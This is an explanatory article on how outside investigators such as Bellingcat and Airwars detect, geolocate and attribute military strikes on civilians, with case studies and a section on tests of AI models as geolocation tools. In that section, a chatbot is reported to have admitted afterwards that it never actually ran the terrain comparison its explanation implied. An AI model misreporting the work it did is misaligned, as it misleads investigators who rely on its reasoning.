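# Detecting military harm from outside: open-source investigation and civilian testimony

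## What does it mean to detect military harm from outside?

Detecting military harm from outside means establishing that an armed force harmed civilians, and if possible which force it was and why, using only what is available to people who have no part in that force. These people include survivors, neighbours and local reporters. Since about 2011 they have also included investigators thousands of kilometres away who work from online video, satellite images and photographs of weapon fragments. People inside the force may also know of the harm, such as the crew that fired, the analyst who watched the video feed or the officer who wrote the report afterwards, but detection from outside does not rely on them.

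Civilian harm is death, injury or loss that civilians suffer through military action, whether or not the action broke the law. An outside alarm is a warning about such harm, given by people who do not belong to the force and have no secret access to it. An insider report is information about such harm that someone who serves in or works for the force provides officially or leaks. Much recent outside work is open-source investigation, which uses material that anyone can lawfully obtain.

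### Why nobody watches an army all the time

Citizens and ministers give an army money and orders, and then largely have to trust it. Political scientists treat this as a principal-agent problem. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, Mathew McCubbins explains that a principal who hands a task to a more expert agent risks getting a result the principal would not have chosen. The risk becomes serious when the agent can act without asking first, its interests differ from the principal's, and the principal cannot effectively check or overturn what it has done. McCubbins was writing about American regulatory agencies, but his account seems to fit an air force in a foreign war at least as well. Commanders choose targets from hour to hour, they have reasons to keep mistakes quiet, and nobody can undo a bombing afterwards.

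Legislatures can in principle see secrets that the public cannot, but few of them scrutinize the military closely. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald (2023), in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated*, compared fifteen democracies and found only one parliament, the German Bundestag, with as much information, interest and influence in military matters as the US Congress. In many of the others, members of the defence committee have no access to classified information, and most committees have very small staffs. Members of the Chilean Congress were still trying to learn how much the military cost. Most of the officers the researchers asked said the legislature was not on their minds, or not much, as they made decisions. In Canada and New Zealand, governments usually suppress scrutiny through party discipline. The three scholars have since turned this work into a book, and Vance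 (2026), in *Book Review*, describes its parliaments as struggling with both capacity and motivation. None of this research concerns air strikes in particular, but a committee that cannot find out what the military spends is unlikely to be able to track individual strikes.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the usual terms for monitoring people who act on another's behalf. In police-patrol oversight, legislators go looking for misconduct. An inspector who reviews a sample of air strikes every three months works the same way. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators wait until affected people complain, as when a villager's account of a strike reaches a parliament through a newspaper.

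McCubbins explains why politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. Waiting for a complaint takes little of their time, the complaint shows that somebody cares, and fixing the problem earns them credit, whereas a patrol may find problems that no voter cares about. They also don't have to master the agency's technical work, because they need only enough information to infer whether the agency is serving their interests. People disagree about how reassuring this should be. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that expects experts to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating amounts to abdicating, and another that considers the existence of extensive oversight sufficient.

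The comforting version of the fire-alarm argument looks weak for bombing abroad. Domestic fire alarms work partly because the law sets them up. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to announce that it is considering an issue, take comments from interested parties and link its decision to the evidence. A factory owner who dislikes a new rule therefore knows about it in advance, knows which agency to blame and has a representative to call. A family under an air strike has no notice and often doesn't know whose aircraft it was. It also has no vote in the country that sent the aircraft, so politicians there have little to gain by responding. Somebody else has to assemble the record and find an audience for it, which is roughly the job outside investigators have taken on.

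Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied this way of thinking to the military in his 2003 book *Armed Servants*. The paper *Agency Theory*, which assesses his model for use in Africa, describes it in full. Civilians want the force to "work" and worry that it will "shirk". In Feaver's sense, even a very busy force shirks if it pursues goals that its civilian masters do not share. He lists six means of monitoring, including limits on what civilians delegate (such as rules of engagement), screening of recruits and officers, withdrawal of authority already given, fire alarms and police patrols. The fire alarms are chiefly the media and defence think tanks. The police patrols are audits, compulsory reports and public hearings, which are much more intrusive. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes in its summary of the theory that cost pushes civilians away from intrusive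 monitoring.

Feaver adds that officers weigh the chance that civilians will punish shirking separately from the chance that civilians will detect it, and he does not assume that detection leads to punishment. Technology has mostly changed detection. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as civilian leaders gain new tools for monitoring operations, officers see their autonomy shrinking and tacit bargaining with the president becomes more common. These tools let a government watch its own forces, but the public gains nothing from them if the government does not release the images.

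Feaver's theory needs two adjustments to fit civilian harm. First, his fire alarms include conscripts and rival services, which belong to the armed forces, so outside alarms are only some of what he calls fire alarms. The second and larger difficulty is that his principal is the civilian government. If a force harms civilians because its government wants or tolerates it, the force is "working" in his terms, and the government does not want to hear about the harm. The alarm then has to reach someone else, such as voters, foreign states or a court.

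Two organisations founded in 2014 regularly raised such alarms. Eliot Higgins, working from his home in Leicester, had begun in 2011 by commenting under news stories about the weapons in Libya's uprising. He then blogged as "Brown Moses" about Syria, a country he had never visited and whose language he did not speak. Pendry, who interviewed him in 2013, writes in *New Technology, War, and Human Rights Reporting* that Higgins lived mainly on public donations and followed some 700 YouTube channels run by activists, fighters and government media. In the summer of 2014 he crowd-funded Bellingcat, a website and collective meant to train others in his techniques, which later became a nonprofit with paid staff. Chris Woods, a British journalist who had earlier investigated American drone strikes, founded Airwars the same year, as a US-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and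 Syria. Bellingcat mostly investigated disputed events one at a time, while Airwars set out to log every local claim of civilian harm it could find.

### Where outside ends and inside begins

One way to tell an outside alarm from an insider report is to ask whether the finding would still exist if everyone in the force had kept silent. This test is more useful than the better-known distinction between open and closed sources. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide for investigators from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), defines information as open if any member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorised access. It classes what an investigator learns by contacting other internet users as closed. By that rule, a survivor's message to a researcher is a closed source even though the survivor is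 outside the force, while a stolen military file is technically open once somebody has posted it online, although everything in it came from inside.

The first case is records that a court forces the state to release. OHCHR counts an ordinary freedom-of-information request as open-source work, because the state owes every applicant the same answer, but it treats material from judicial processes as closed. Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, likewise exclude whatever investigators obtain through service of legal process. A newspaper that requests records, is refused and then sues doesn't fit neatly into either category. The records are easier to classify using the question about silence. Members of the force wrote the files, so the contents are insider reports, though reluctant ones. This includes the Pentagon casualty records that the New York Times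 obtained through requests and lawsuits. If such a file begins with a complaint from a resident, that complaint is still an outside alarm, whoever stores it.

A soldier's public post is harder to classify. Anyone may look at it, so an investigator who finds it and raises the alarm does so from outside. Yet the evidence exists only because someone in the force filmed and shared it. Mehandru and Koenig point out that perpetrators who boast on Facebook or Twitter can give away their location, and that their posts may even reveal their intent. This case is probably best described as an outside alarm that relies on evidence from an insider. (A soldier who posts in order to expose a killing has simply made an insider report in public.) The dependence on insiders matters because such evidence disappears when commanders confiscate phones, and it might hardly exist in an AI-run force, where AI systems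 do most of the selecting, deciding and striking and few humans see the operations.

Suppose a reporter uses public video to work out where and when a missile landed and what type it was, and an official who has read the strike log confirms anonymously that his own side fired it. It seems best to say that outsiders detected the harm and an insider supplied the attribution, that is, the identity of the responsible force. Readers can check the video evidence more easily than the anonymous confirmation. In the Reuters Institute's *How Bellingcat collects, verifies and archives digital evidence of war crimes* (2023), Nick Waters, who works on Bellingcat's record of the war in Ukraine, drew a similar contrast between his team's habit of combining many pieces of evidence and Seymour Hersh's reliance on one unnamed source in an article on the Nord Stream pipeline.

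### The steps an alarm must pass

There are seven steps from a death to a government's answer: harm, a surviving trace, collection, verification, attribution, publication and official response. The August 2013 nerve-gas attack on eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, went through all seven, and Pendry has traced its course. By then, international news organisations had pulled their staff reporters out of Syria because of kidnappings. The surviving traces were spent rockets and about 70 videos that residents had posted on YouTube, some showing children dying.

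Somebody then had to collect this material. Higgins estimated that 100 to 300 new videos from Syria appeared on a typical day and that 0.1 per cent were of interest, or about one every three to ten days. Social media moderators also kept deleting the videos. To guard against loss and tampering, archivists now copy each file, compute a hash (a string of letters and numbers that comes out differently if anyone alters the file), and store the hash separately from the copy.

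Verification means checking that a video shows what its uploader claims. Mehandru and Koenig name three common traps: old footage given a new date or place, staged scenes, and technical manipulation, which now includes AI-generated "deep fakes". Attribution was the contested step in Ghouta because the rebels and the army immediately blamed each other. Higgins and the security consultant Dan Kaszeta argued that the rockets were of a design unique to the Syrian army. This well-known outside investigation relied partly on evidence from the army itself, whose units had published publicity videos of themselves using the same type of rocket.

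Higgins published his analysis on his blog, and the Guardian took it up. Within weeks, Human Rights Watch issued a report that included his findings and blamed the Syrian military. Days later, United Nations inspectors confirmed the direction the rockets had come from but, under their terms of reference, declined to say who had fired them. The Syrian government continued to deny responsibility.

The order of the steps can vary. Ghouta's residents published before anyone had verified anything, and attribution sometimes comes years after the other steps. But in any order, a failure at one step can stop a case from going further. If each of the six steps after the harm had an 80 per cent chance of success, given success at the earlier steps, about 26 per cent of cases would reach an official response (0.8⁶). The 80 per cent figure is invented, and real chances surely differ a great deal between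 a capital city and a remote valley, but the arithmetic suggests why fairly good odds at every step can still leave most harm without an official response.

### Four tests for comparing methods

A method's reach is the share and kinds of harm it can detect. A method may be excellent on the cases it covers and still miss most of what happened. By February 2023, Bellingcat's database for Ukraine held 1,094 incidents, according to the Reuters Institute. Waters's team did not interview witnesses, because its members lacked the training and did not want to contaminate testimony, so they tended to omit events such as the killings in Bucha. The total therefore reflects what a small team could verify with its chosen tools and should not be read as a count of attacks on civilians.

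Lag is the time from the harm to some later point, and a lag figure means little unless that point is stated. A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Local people had been posting pictures of unusual military equipment, including the missile launcher. The Dutch-led team of police investigators announced on 28 September 2016 that the launcher had come from Russia. The lag was a little over 26 months to that official finding but far shorter to the first public evidence.

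The same case shows resistance to denial, which is how well a finding stands up when the accused force disputes it. Russian authorities first blamed a Ukrainian launcher and later offered numerous other explanations, but the police team discounted them all. For Pendry, the strength of Higgins's methods is that anyone can easily check the evidence. This helps a finding survive a denial, but it does not oblige anyone to withdraw the denial, and Russia did not withdraw its own.

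Depth is how much a method reveals: that harm occurred, who did it, or why. The outside evidence on Ghouta showed who did it, but could not show who gave the order or what they expected the rockets to do. The reasons for a strike, such as bad intelligence, an ignored warning or a deliberate choice, are usually found in the force's orders and logs or in its members' memories, so an insider can often explain in a sentence what outsiders cannot reconstruct. Greater depth also tends to mean less reach. A running list of locally reported deaths can cover a whole war but explain almost none of them, while a reconstruction that takes months may explain one strike very well.

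## How do investigators establish where, when and with what weapon a strike was made?

Almost every reconstruction of a strike begins with a video that people have already copied, cropped and recaptioned. Investigators look first for the earliest copy online, because reposts tend to lose the original caption and upload time, and each platform compresses the picture again. Bellingcat and GLAN, in their *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022), require investigators to cite the first uploader even if they came across the clip somewhere else, and to keep any later copy that is longer or sharper. (GLAN, the Global Legal Action Network, is an organisation of lawyers.)

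The Ukraine team searches in English, Ukrainian and Russian, mixes neutral terms with partisan ones, and logs every query so that others can repeat the search. One investigator using a new research account saw mostly mainstream coverage, such as the BBC's, for about a week before the platforms' algorithms began recommending obscure local posts. A browser plug-in records each page he opens, and the archive Mnemonic preserves the videos.

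Investigators can check where a video comes from without trusting the person who posted it, since even a propagandist can post a genuine video. They look for other recordings of the same event. In an interview with the Reuters Institute, Nick Waters called all the posts and pictures that an event leaves online its "digital ripple", and he considers the whole ripple very hard to fake.

### Finding the place

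Geolocation means establishing the exact spot where someone took a photo or video. An investigator lists everything in the frame that will not have moved, such as the skyline, the road layout, shop signs, power lines and the shapes of roofs. Some of these features narrow the area to search. Radu Casapu is a world champion at GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street-level photo was taken. He told Georgia Tech that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which are often the same throughout a country, and then turns to vegetation, landscape and architecture. People who upload strike videos usually name a town, which gives investigators a starting point that they still have to check.

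Matching a video to a satellite image is mostly geometry. If a minaret stands exactly behind a water tower in the video, the camera was somewhere on the line that runs through both on the satellite image. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

Each additional feature that matches the satellite image makes a coincidence less likely. If one place in ten would match each feature by chance, and the features were independent, only one place in 100,000 would match all five. In practice the features are not independent, because Soviet-era housing estates repeat the same blocks and spacing in city after city. A single mismatch can therefore matter more than another match. A missing chimney may mean that the investigator has the wrong street, or only that the chimney is newer than the satellite image, so the image's date matters too.

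Someone may also have tampered with the map. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under pasted squares of fake forest. Other providers' images still showed the buildings.

A second person then repeats the match. Bellingcat's Ukraine team had Waters as lead, six investigators for the first pass and three reviewers. Its own researchers also vet what volunteers contribute. The check is probably most useful when the reviewer starts from the video without seeing the first answer, because it is hard not to see a match once a colleague has drawn coloured boxes around two similar roofs.

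This gives the position of the camera, but the explosion may have been kilometres away. Investigators can work out the distance from the delay between the flash and the bang. Light from the flash arrives at once, while sound travels at about 343 m per second in air at 20°C, so a delay of six seconds means a distance of 6 × 343 = 2,058 m. On a freezing day sound travels at about 331 m per second, which gives 1,986 m, so ignoring the temperature would cause an error of about 70 m. The distance puts the explosion on a circle around the camera, and the direction of the flash in the frame shows where on that circle it happened. The calculation fails if someone has edited the clip or if sound and picture are out of sync, so it helps to have a second camera whose circle passes through the same point.

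### Finding the time

Investigators begin chronolocation, which means establishing when someone took a photo or video, by finding the earliest and latest possible dates. A clip posted on 12 March shows something that happened on or before that day. A serial number may prove that a weapon left the factory after a certain date, so the strike came later still. Satellite images from before and after the damage narrow the range at both ends.

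Shadows can narrow the time to minutes. On level ground, a vertical object and its shadow form a right-angled triangle:

tan(sun elevation) = object height / shadow length

If a post 2 m high casts a shadow of 3.46 m, then 2 / 3.46 = 0.578, which means that the sun was 30 degrees above the horizon. In Kharkiv on 20 March, the sun is at that height twice, at about 9:07 and 14:18. The shadow points northwest in the morning, when the sun is in the southeast, and northeast in the afternoon. Investigators already know from geolocation which way the street runs, so they can work out the shadow's direction. If it points northeast, the time was about 14:18. Free websites such as SunCalc calculate the sun's position for a given place, date and time.

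The precision of this method depends on the time of day. If the investigator measures the shadow 5 per cent too long, the estimated time in this example shifts by about ten minutes. At midday the same mistake could shift it by nearly an hour, because the sun's height hardly changes then, so the shadow's direction is a better guide. Shadows alone also cannot establish the date. The sun takes almost the same path over Kharkiv around 23 September as on 20 March, so investigators need the upload date or the weather to tell spring from autumn.

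### From a fragment to an owner

Investigators identify a weapon by comparing features of its remains, such as the diameter of a tube, the spacing of bolts, the shape of a fin or a maker's plate, with reference pictures. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* describes one such comparison after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The New York Times matched photographed fragments to Tomahawk missile parts that the portal had archived from Yemen, and the serial numbers fitted the US Department of Defense's labelling. The newspaper could not confirm where the fragments had been picked up, which is usually the weakness of this kind of evidence. A clear photograph can make the type of weapon close to certain, but because people can move fragments, linking one to a particular crater depends on how good the footage of it lying there is.

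Markings on a weapon show who made it, but the maker is often not the user. Waters and the Yemeni journalist Rawan Shaif spent part of 2019 looking for British munitions at civilian sites in Yemen. Such a find would have pointed to a country that had bought British weapons, and investigators could then have narrowed the attribution by elimination. Only the Saudi-led coalition was flying bombers over Houthi territory at the time, so an air-dropped British bomb would have been strong evidence that the coalition was responsible, but rather weak evidence against any one of its members.

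How much a weapon's type proves about who fired it depends on who else has it, and if both sides do, the type alone proves almost nothing. The "Volcano" rockets used in the 2013 Ghouta attack pointed to government forces. Pendry recounts that they appeared to come from Syrian arms factories and that online videos showed them being used against opposition forces from 2012 onwards. The remaining doubt was whether rebels could have captured some.

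Flight paths can provide evidence that weapon fragments do not. Public tracking sites show aircraft that broadcast their position, but combat aircraft commonly switch their transponders off, so the lack of a recorded flight does not rule out an air force's involvement. People on the ground can provide better evidence. In 2019, the New York Times investigated air strikes that had hit four Syrian hospitals within twelve hours that May. Volunteer spotters had logged Russian aircraft overhead, and in radio recordings Russian pilots reported releasing their weapons at the times the hospitals were hit. If several air forces use the same airspace, an aircraft's presence nearby is only suggestive, but a pilot's report of releasing a weapon at the time of the strike leaves very little room for another explanation.

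Bellingcat and GLAN express confidence in their findings with phrases such as "suggests" and "strongly indicates" rather than percentages. They use "must have" only for conclusions that follow from a fixed fact, such as an upload date. They are even stricter about death tolls, and advise team members not to attempt a count. They report a number as established only if they can match evidence such as a death certificate or a gravestone to footage of the victims.

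### The launcher that shot down MH17

Attributing a strike takes a lot of work when both sides own the weapon, as in Bellingcat's best-known case in Ukraine, the destruction of flight MH17 by a missile on 17 July 2014. The missile came from a Buk, a tracked air-defence vehicle that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both used. Pendry writes that armed separatists kept outsiders away from the crash site and that local people were afraid to speak freely. But they had photographed and filmed a Buk on the back of a lorry in several towns that day.

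One photograph showed the vehicle passing a row of shops. Higgins asked his readers for help, and they traced the name on a shop sign to an address in Torez, then confirmed the street from a driver's video on YouTube. The shadows indicated that the picture was taken at about 12:30, before the aircraft went down at about 16:20. Similar work on the other pictures traced a route east from Donetsk to an area near Snizhne, in separatist-held territory.

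Another video, released by the Ukrainian government, showed a Buk on a lorry with a missile apparently missing. Russia's defence ministry said a billboard in the background proved the location was Krasnoarmiisk, a town under Ukrainian control. Investigators matched the billboard, the overhead wires and the buildings to a junction in separatist-controlled Luhansk, on the way to the Russian border. Residents then photographed the spot, and their photographs confirmed the match.

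To find out whose Buk it was, Bellingcat turned to Russian social media, where people had posted videos of a military convoy leaving the Kursk region for the Ukrainian border in late June. One launcher in the convoy had the same damage to its rubber side skirt, paint marks and traces of a painted number as the one in Donetsk. In November 2014 Bellingcat attributed it to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade and called it "3x2", because the middle digit had worn away. In 2016 it concluded from older photographs that the number was 332. The identification is strong because wear and dents differ between vehicles, and several independent marks agreed. The Dutch-led police team made its own comparison and named the same brigade in May 2018.

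The launch site was harder to establish because no published video showed the missile leaving the ground. A resident of Torez had photographed a thin trail of smoke, and the line of sight led to farmland south of Snizhne, where satellite images showed scorched ground. This evidence is only moderately strong, since smoke and a burnt field could have had other causes in a war zone in July. The police, who also had witnesses and intercepted telephone calls, placed the launcher in a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi.

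Bellingcat could name the brigade but could not show who was in the Buk on 17 July, who gave the order, or what they believed they were shooting at. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in bringing the Buk to the field and using it, but the court could not identify the crew either.

### Mistakes and corrections

An error in the Ghouta investigation has persisted even after it was corrected. Pendry writes that United Nations inspectors traced the rockets to a Syrian army base, but the inspectors published only compass bearings, which give direction but not distance. Human Rights Watch and the New York Times extended the bearings on a map until they crossed at a Republican Guard base more than 9 km from where the sarin rockets had landed. The rocket specialists Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol then calculated that the Volcano, with its bulky warhead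 and small motor, could fly only 2 or 3 km, too short a range to reach the impact sites from the base. The Times reported the revision in December 2013. The case against the Syrian army then relied more on the rocket's design and less on the base.

A second error came from using one camera to locate a projectile. An Al Jazeera clip showed a projectile breaking apart seconds before an explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023, and several news organisations took it for a Palestinian rocket that had fallen on the hospital. A single camera shows the direction of a light in the night sky but gives almost no idea of its distance. A week later, the New York Times synchronised the clip with videos from other cameras and drew the lines of sight. It found that the projectile had come from Israel and exploded about two miles from the hospital, so it was probably unrelated to the blast.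 This removed the clip as evidence but did not establish who had caused the explosion.

In both cases, outsiders found the mistake by redoing the geometry from public material. Such corrections depend on someone choosing to check, and most strikes attract far less attention than these two.

### AI models as geolocation tools

Finding the right town or street can take a person days, so Bellingcat has been testing since 2023 whether AI models can do it. That year, according to a report carried by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Microsoft's Bing chatbot could imitate the way researchers reason about a picture but could not find the place. Two years later the models had become useful. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) summarises Bellingcat's June 2025 test, in which 20 models tried to place 25 travel photos. A few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens,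 a reverse image search tool, and the rest did worse.

Bellingcat repeated the test in August 2025 with 24 models and 20 of the photos, leaving out five it had since published. It scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (a specific and correct neighbourhood, trail or landmark). According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Google's AI Mode came first, while OpenAI's new GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, the June winner. A photo of a beach hotel with a Ferris wheel in Noordwijk, a Dutch town that only AI Mode identified, led to a typical mistake. Most older models recognised the Netherlands but chose Scheveningen, a resort with a well-known wheel on its pier, and two versions of GPT-5 chose France.

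In the latest, harder round, Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 photos that had never been online and asked for a single pair of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the photos within 1 km, and the best of them put more than half within 25 km. None came close to finding the exact spot every time.

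GeoGuessr's scoring barely distinguishes between errors that matter in an air-strike investigation. A guess that is d kilometres off earns roughly 5,000 × e^(−d/1,493) points, so an error of 500 m earns 4,998 points and an error of 5 km earns 4,983, though the larger error could lead an investigator to the wrong hospital. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, on which an improvement from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as one from 500 km to 50 km.

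Other tests support this, though their figures vary widely. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a median error of 37 km for its best model on 6,000 social media photos, with 23.7 per cent of guesses within 1 km. The strongest GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 km, but they worked from different pictures and could look around the scene. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), reports a median error of 0.39 km for ChatGPT and 259 km for Gemini. The site's fact-checkers used ten photos and ran the test once, so a single bad guess could change the ranking. Gemini placed the photo they had rated easiest, a street in central Los Angeles, in Japan.

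When the models are wrong, they tend to choose a more famous place. In Anthropic's test, two models mistook a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town for a more famous one in New Zealand, much as the earlier models had picked the wheel at Scheveningen. Models also tend to do better on cities and landmarks, and better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with fewer pictures online. Anthropic says its test does not closely resemble pinpointing a spot on a thinly populated battlefield. Holiday photos are also in daylight and in focus, unlike much footage of air strikes, so the scores above probably overstate how well the models would locate air strikes.

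Even so, a correct guess within 25 km is useful because it leaves just under 2,000 square kilometres to search, about a third of one per cent of Ukraine. The investigator must then do the matching described above, and cannot safely use the model's explanation as a substitute. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with champion players, including Casapu, and found that large commercial models rivalled the experts at naming the place but were worse at giving reasons that someone else could check. In The Paper's test, ChatGPT wrote afterwards that it had never actually run a terrain comparison in Google Earth. Higgins, whom Willison (2025) quotes, compared the new models to an electric whisk, which speeds up the work but still leaves the cook to check the result.

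## How does Airwars turn local reports into a record of civilian harm?

Airwars gathers local claims of civilian harm, groups those about the same event, and grades how well they support one another, because reconstructing strikes one by one is too slow to cover a whole war. Each record starts as a set of allegations, and how close it comes to a finding of fact depends on the evidence that emerges later.

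### From posts to an incident

Airwars researchers search news sites and social media in the local language every day. According to Airwars' *Methodology*, their sources range from news agencies and NGOs to residents' groups, YouTube footage and Facebook "martyrs' pages" that commemorate the dead. They occasionally link to militant propaganda, which they label. The *Methodology note* (2023) says that for the war in Gaza they include sources of any political affiliation, and judge each by how close it was to the event and how much detail it gives.

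Airwars also saves a copy of each source. One is a video from the Telegram channel akhbarefori (2026) in which a pupil from the school in Minab recalls the day of the attack. The archive keeps the video's Persian caption, a translation, the time it was posted on 7 March and the time it was saved two days later. Airwars' *Casualty Recording* reports 192,885 preserved items for 12,550 incidents, or about 15 per incident.

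Airwars defines an incident as one time and place at which sources allege that civilians were harmed. Researchers put ten posts about the same house on the same evening into one record, so a death that ten people mention counts once. If nobody knows the exact time or place, researchers pool the deaths in a single incident until they learn more. The number of incidents therefore depends on how precisely people reported the bombing as well as on how much bombing there was.

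Airwars calls a location exact only if images show a strike there and its geolocators can match the images to a satellite picture. A report that names a school is not enough, even if the school is easy to find on a map, because the bomb may have landed next door. Researchers record such a case as "nearby landmark", and vaguer ones as a street, a village or just a province.

Airwars researchers then compare each incident with what the armed forces have published. In Gaza, they call a strike "declared" if a force has accepted that it hit that specific place or target, and "likely" if at least two sources blame the same force. If the sources disagree, or none blames anyone, the strike is "contested". After drone debris fell on a house in Erbil, Iraq, in March 2026, the researchers found no source that said who was responsible. Their entry in the *Civilian Casualty Archive* lists Iranian, US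 and Israeli forces as possible perpetrators.

Vague military announcements make this matching harder. During the war against Islamic State, the US-led Coalition generally named only the largest population centre in the province where it had struck, and Russia named only the governorate. A Coalition "strike" could mean one weapon from one aircraft or dozens from several, so researchers could not have known how many explosions to look for even with a complete list of strikes.

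### Counting and naming the dead

Each record gives a lowest and a highest figure for the dead and the injured. Researchers use the latest figure from each source, so if a news site reports five deaths and later ten, they use ten. They count people missing under rubble as dead only once a source reports their deaths. The rule is different at sea, where there may be no body to find. Airwars' *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026) explains that researchers assume missing sailors have died if nobody reports a rescue within 96 hours.

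The ranges can be very wide. For a strike on the Absardar neighbourhood of Tehran on 1 March 2026, the archive gives 12 to 89 injured civilians. The minimum can also be zero. A strike on the home of Iran's former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad damaged a high school. Some early reports of student deaths were later denied, so the record gives zero to two civilian deaths.

Researchers treat the dead as civilians unless a source says otherwise. If sources disagree about someone's status, the researchers set the minimum to zero for both civilians and fighters. This works well for open disagreements, but it does not help when no source says that a dead person was a fighter. The civilian minimum can therefore rise when an armed group hides its losses or when relatives would rather not mention that a son was a fighter.

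Names help prevent double counting and, to some extent, invented deaths, because other people can check whether a named person existed and died. Airwars publishes names wherever it can, often with photographs, and relatives can ask it to add or remove a picture. It treats every record as "live" and revises it as new information arrives.

A name can also connect an official admission to a person. The Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty from its strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and reproduced the condolence letter his family received from the US Department of Defense.

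### What the grades mean

Airwars gives most incidents one of five grades. The numbers below come from its archive in late July 2026, when it held 14,130 incidents, 1,141 of them with none of these grades.

| Grade | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A specific force accepts responsibility for killing or injuring the civilians | 423 |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a force confirmed or probably carried out an action nearby on that date | 6,422 |
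| Weak | Only one source so far, though often with victims' details or pictures | 1,662 |
| Contested | Sources make competing claims about who was responsible | 4,202 |
| Discounted | Evidence shows that the dead were fighters, that another party was probably responsible, or that no civilian came to harm | 280 |

The word "confirmed" can mislead, because Airwars uses it only when a military has admitted responsibility, however strong the other evidence is. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* quotes an Associated Press report that Airwars had identified 157 of the people who died at the Minab school. Five months after the strike, the United States had not accepted responsibility, so the incident did not qualify as confirmed. Al-Rawi's death, an incident with a single victim, did qualify. About 3 per cent of the archive's incidents are confirmed. This figure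 reflects how much armed forces have admitted, and we can infer little from it about how many of the other records are accurate.

For civilian deaths to be confirmed, an admission has to cover the harm as well as the strike. An Israeli military spokesman confirmed the strikes on al-Tabi'een school in Gaza City on 10 August 2024, and Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* puts the civilian death toll there at 77 or more. His statement is enough for Airwars to class the strike as declared, but it would class the deaths as confirmed only if Israel accepted that it had killed civilians. US forces decide whether to accept a report of civilian harm through a credibility assessment, an internal judgement on whether the report is more likely than not to be true.

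Airwars' criteria for grading an incident as "fair" vary slightly between wars. Airwars found that people in Gaza seldom name Israel explicitly because they take it for granted who is bombing them, so it grades an otherwise credible incident there as fair even if only one source names the force. For attacks on ships in the 2026 Iran war, an incident can be graded fair even if no source blames anyone. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean that the numbers of fair incidents in Gaza and Syria are not strictly comparable.

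### The wedding at Kuhestak

Incident USIR260901a took place in Kuhestak, a small town on Iran's southern coast. On the evening of 1 September 2026, explosions hit a compound where guests had gathered for the wedding of a fisherman's daughter. Airwars's record, dated 3 September, lists five people killed (two children and three women) and 67 to 74 injured.

The early death tolls were inconsistent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the province's deputy governor, Ahmad Nafisi, had told state television that two people had died, while PBS reported that he gave a figure of five just after the strike. The next day, state media put the toll at four, with at least 68 wounded. That Thursday, a fifth victim died in hospital, bringing the total to five. Researchers who use each source's latest figure can discard the two and the four, so the record gives a single figure for deaths but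 a range for injuries.

NDTV named the dead as Amir Ali Karimi, aged 4, Mohammad Mallahi, 16, Asieh Molaeinezhad, 22, Kolsoom Mallahi Nezhadnia, 43, and Zarkhatoun Taheri, 50. These names and ages fit the two children and three women in Airwars' record and make it easier to see that the different tolls refer to the same people. Airwars published its record on the day Molaeinezhad died, so researchers either counted her within hours or added her later.

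It was less obvious whether this was one incident or two. AP's *What to know about a reported US airstrike that hit a wedding* (2026) cites a rights group that believed the teenager had died in a separate strike on a nearby communications tower. Airwars puts the tower 360 to 430 feet (about 110 to 130 metres) from the celebration and covers all the strikes in one record. Splitting the record would have added an incident to its archive without changing the number of deaths.

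US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had announced strikes that day on Iranian air defences, radar systems and maritime assets. The announcement showed that US forces were active, but it listed general types of target rather than a strike on a particular place. L'Orient Today's *Deadly strike on Iranian wedding likely direct hit by US munition* describes an analysis of the physical evidence, in which weapons experts reviewed images verified by Reuters and judged a direct hit more likely than a ricochet off another target.

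This evidence is enough for "fair" under Airwars' rules, but not for "confirmed". Axios' *U.S. military reviewing deadly strike on Iranian wedding* (2026) reported a review within days, but on 5 December Ziabari was still asking, in *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* (2026), where the official investigation was.

### What the records add up to

By October 2017, Airwars estimated that the Coalition had killed at least 5,961 civilians in Iraq and Syria, while the Coalition acknowledged 801. The gap alone does not show which figure was more accurate, because the Coalition counted only deaths it had examined and accepted, and Airwars relied on public claims that it mostly could not check on the ground. Researchers later checked claims on the ground in Raqqa.

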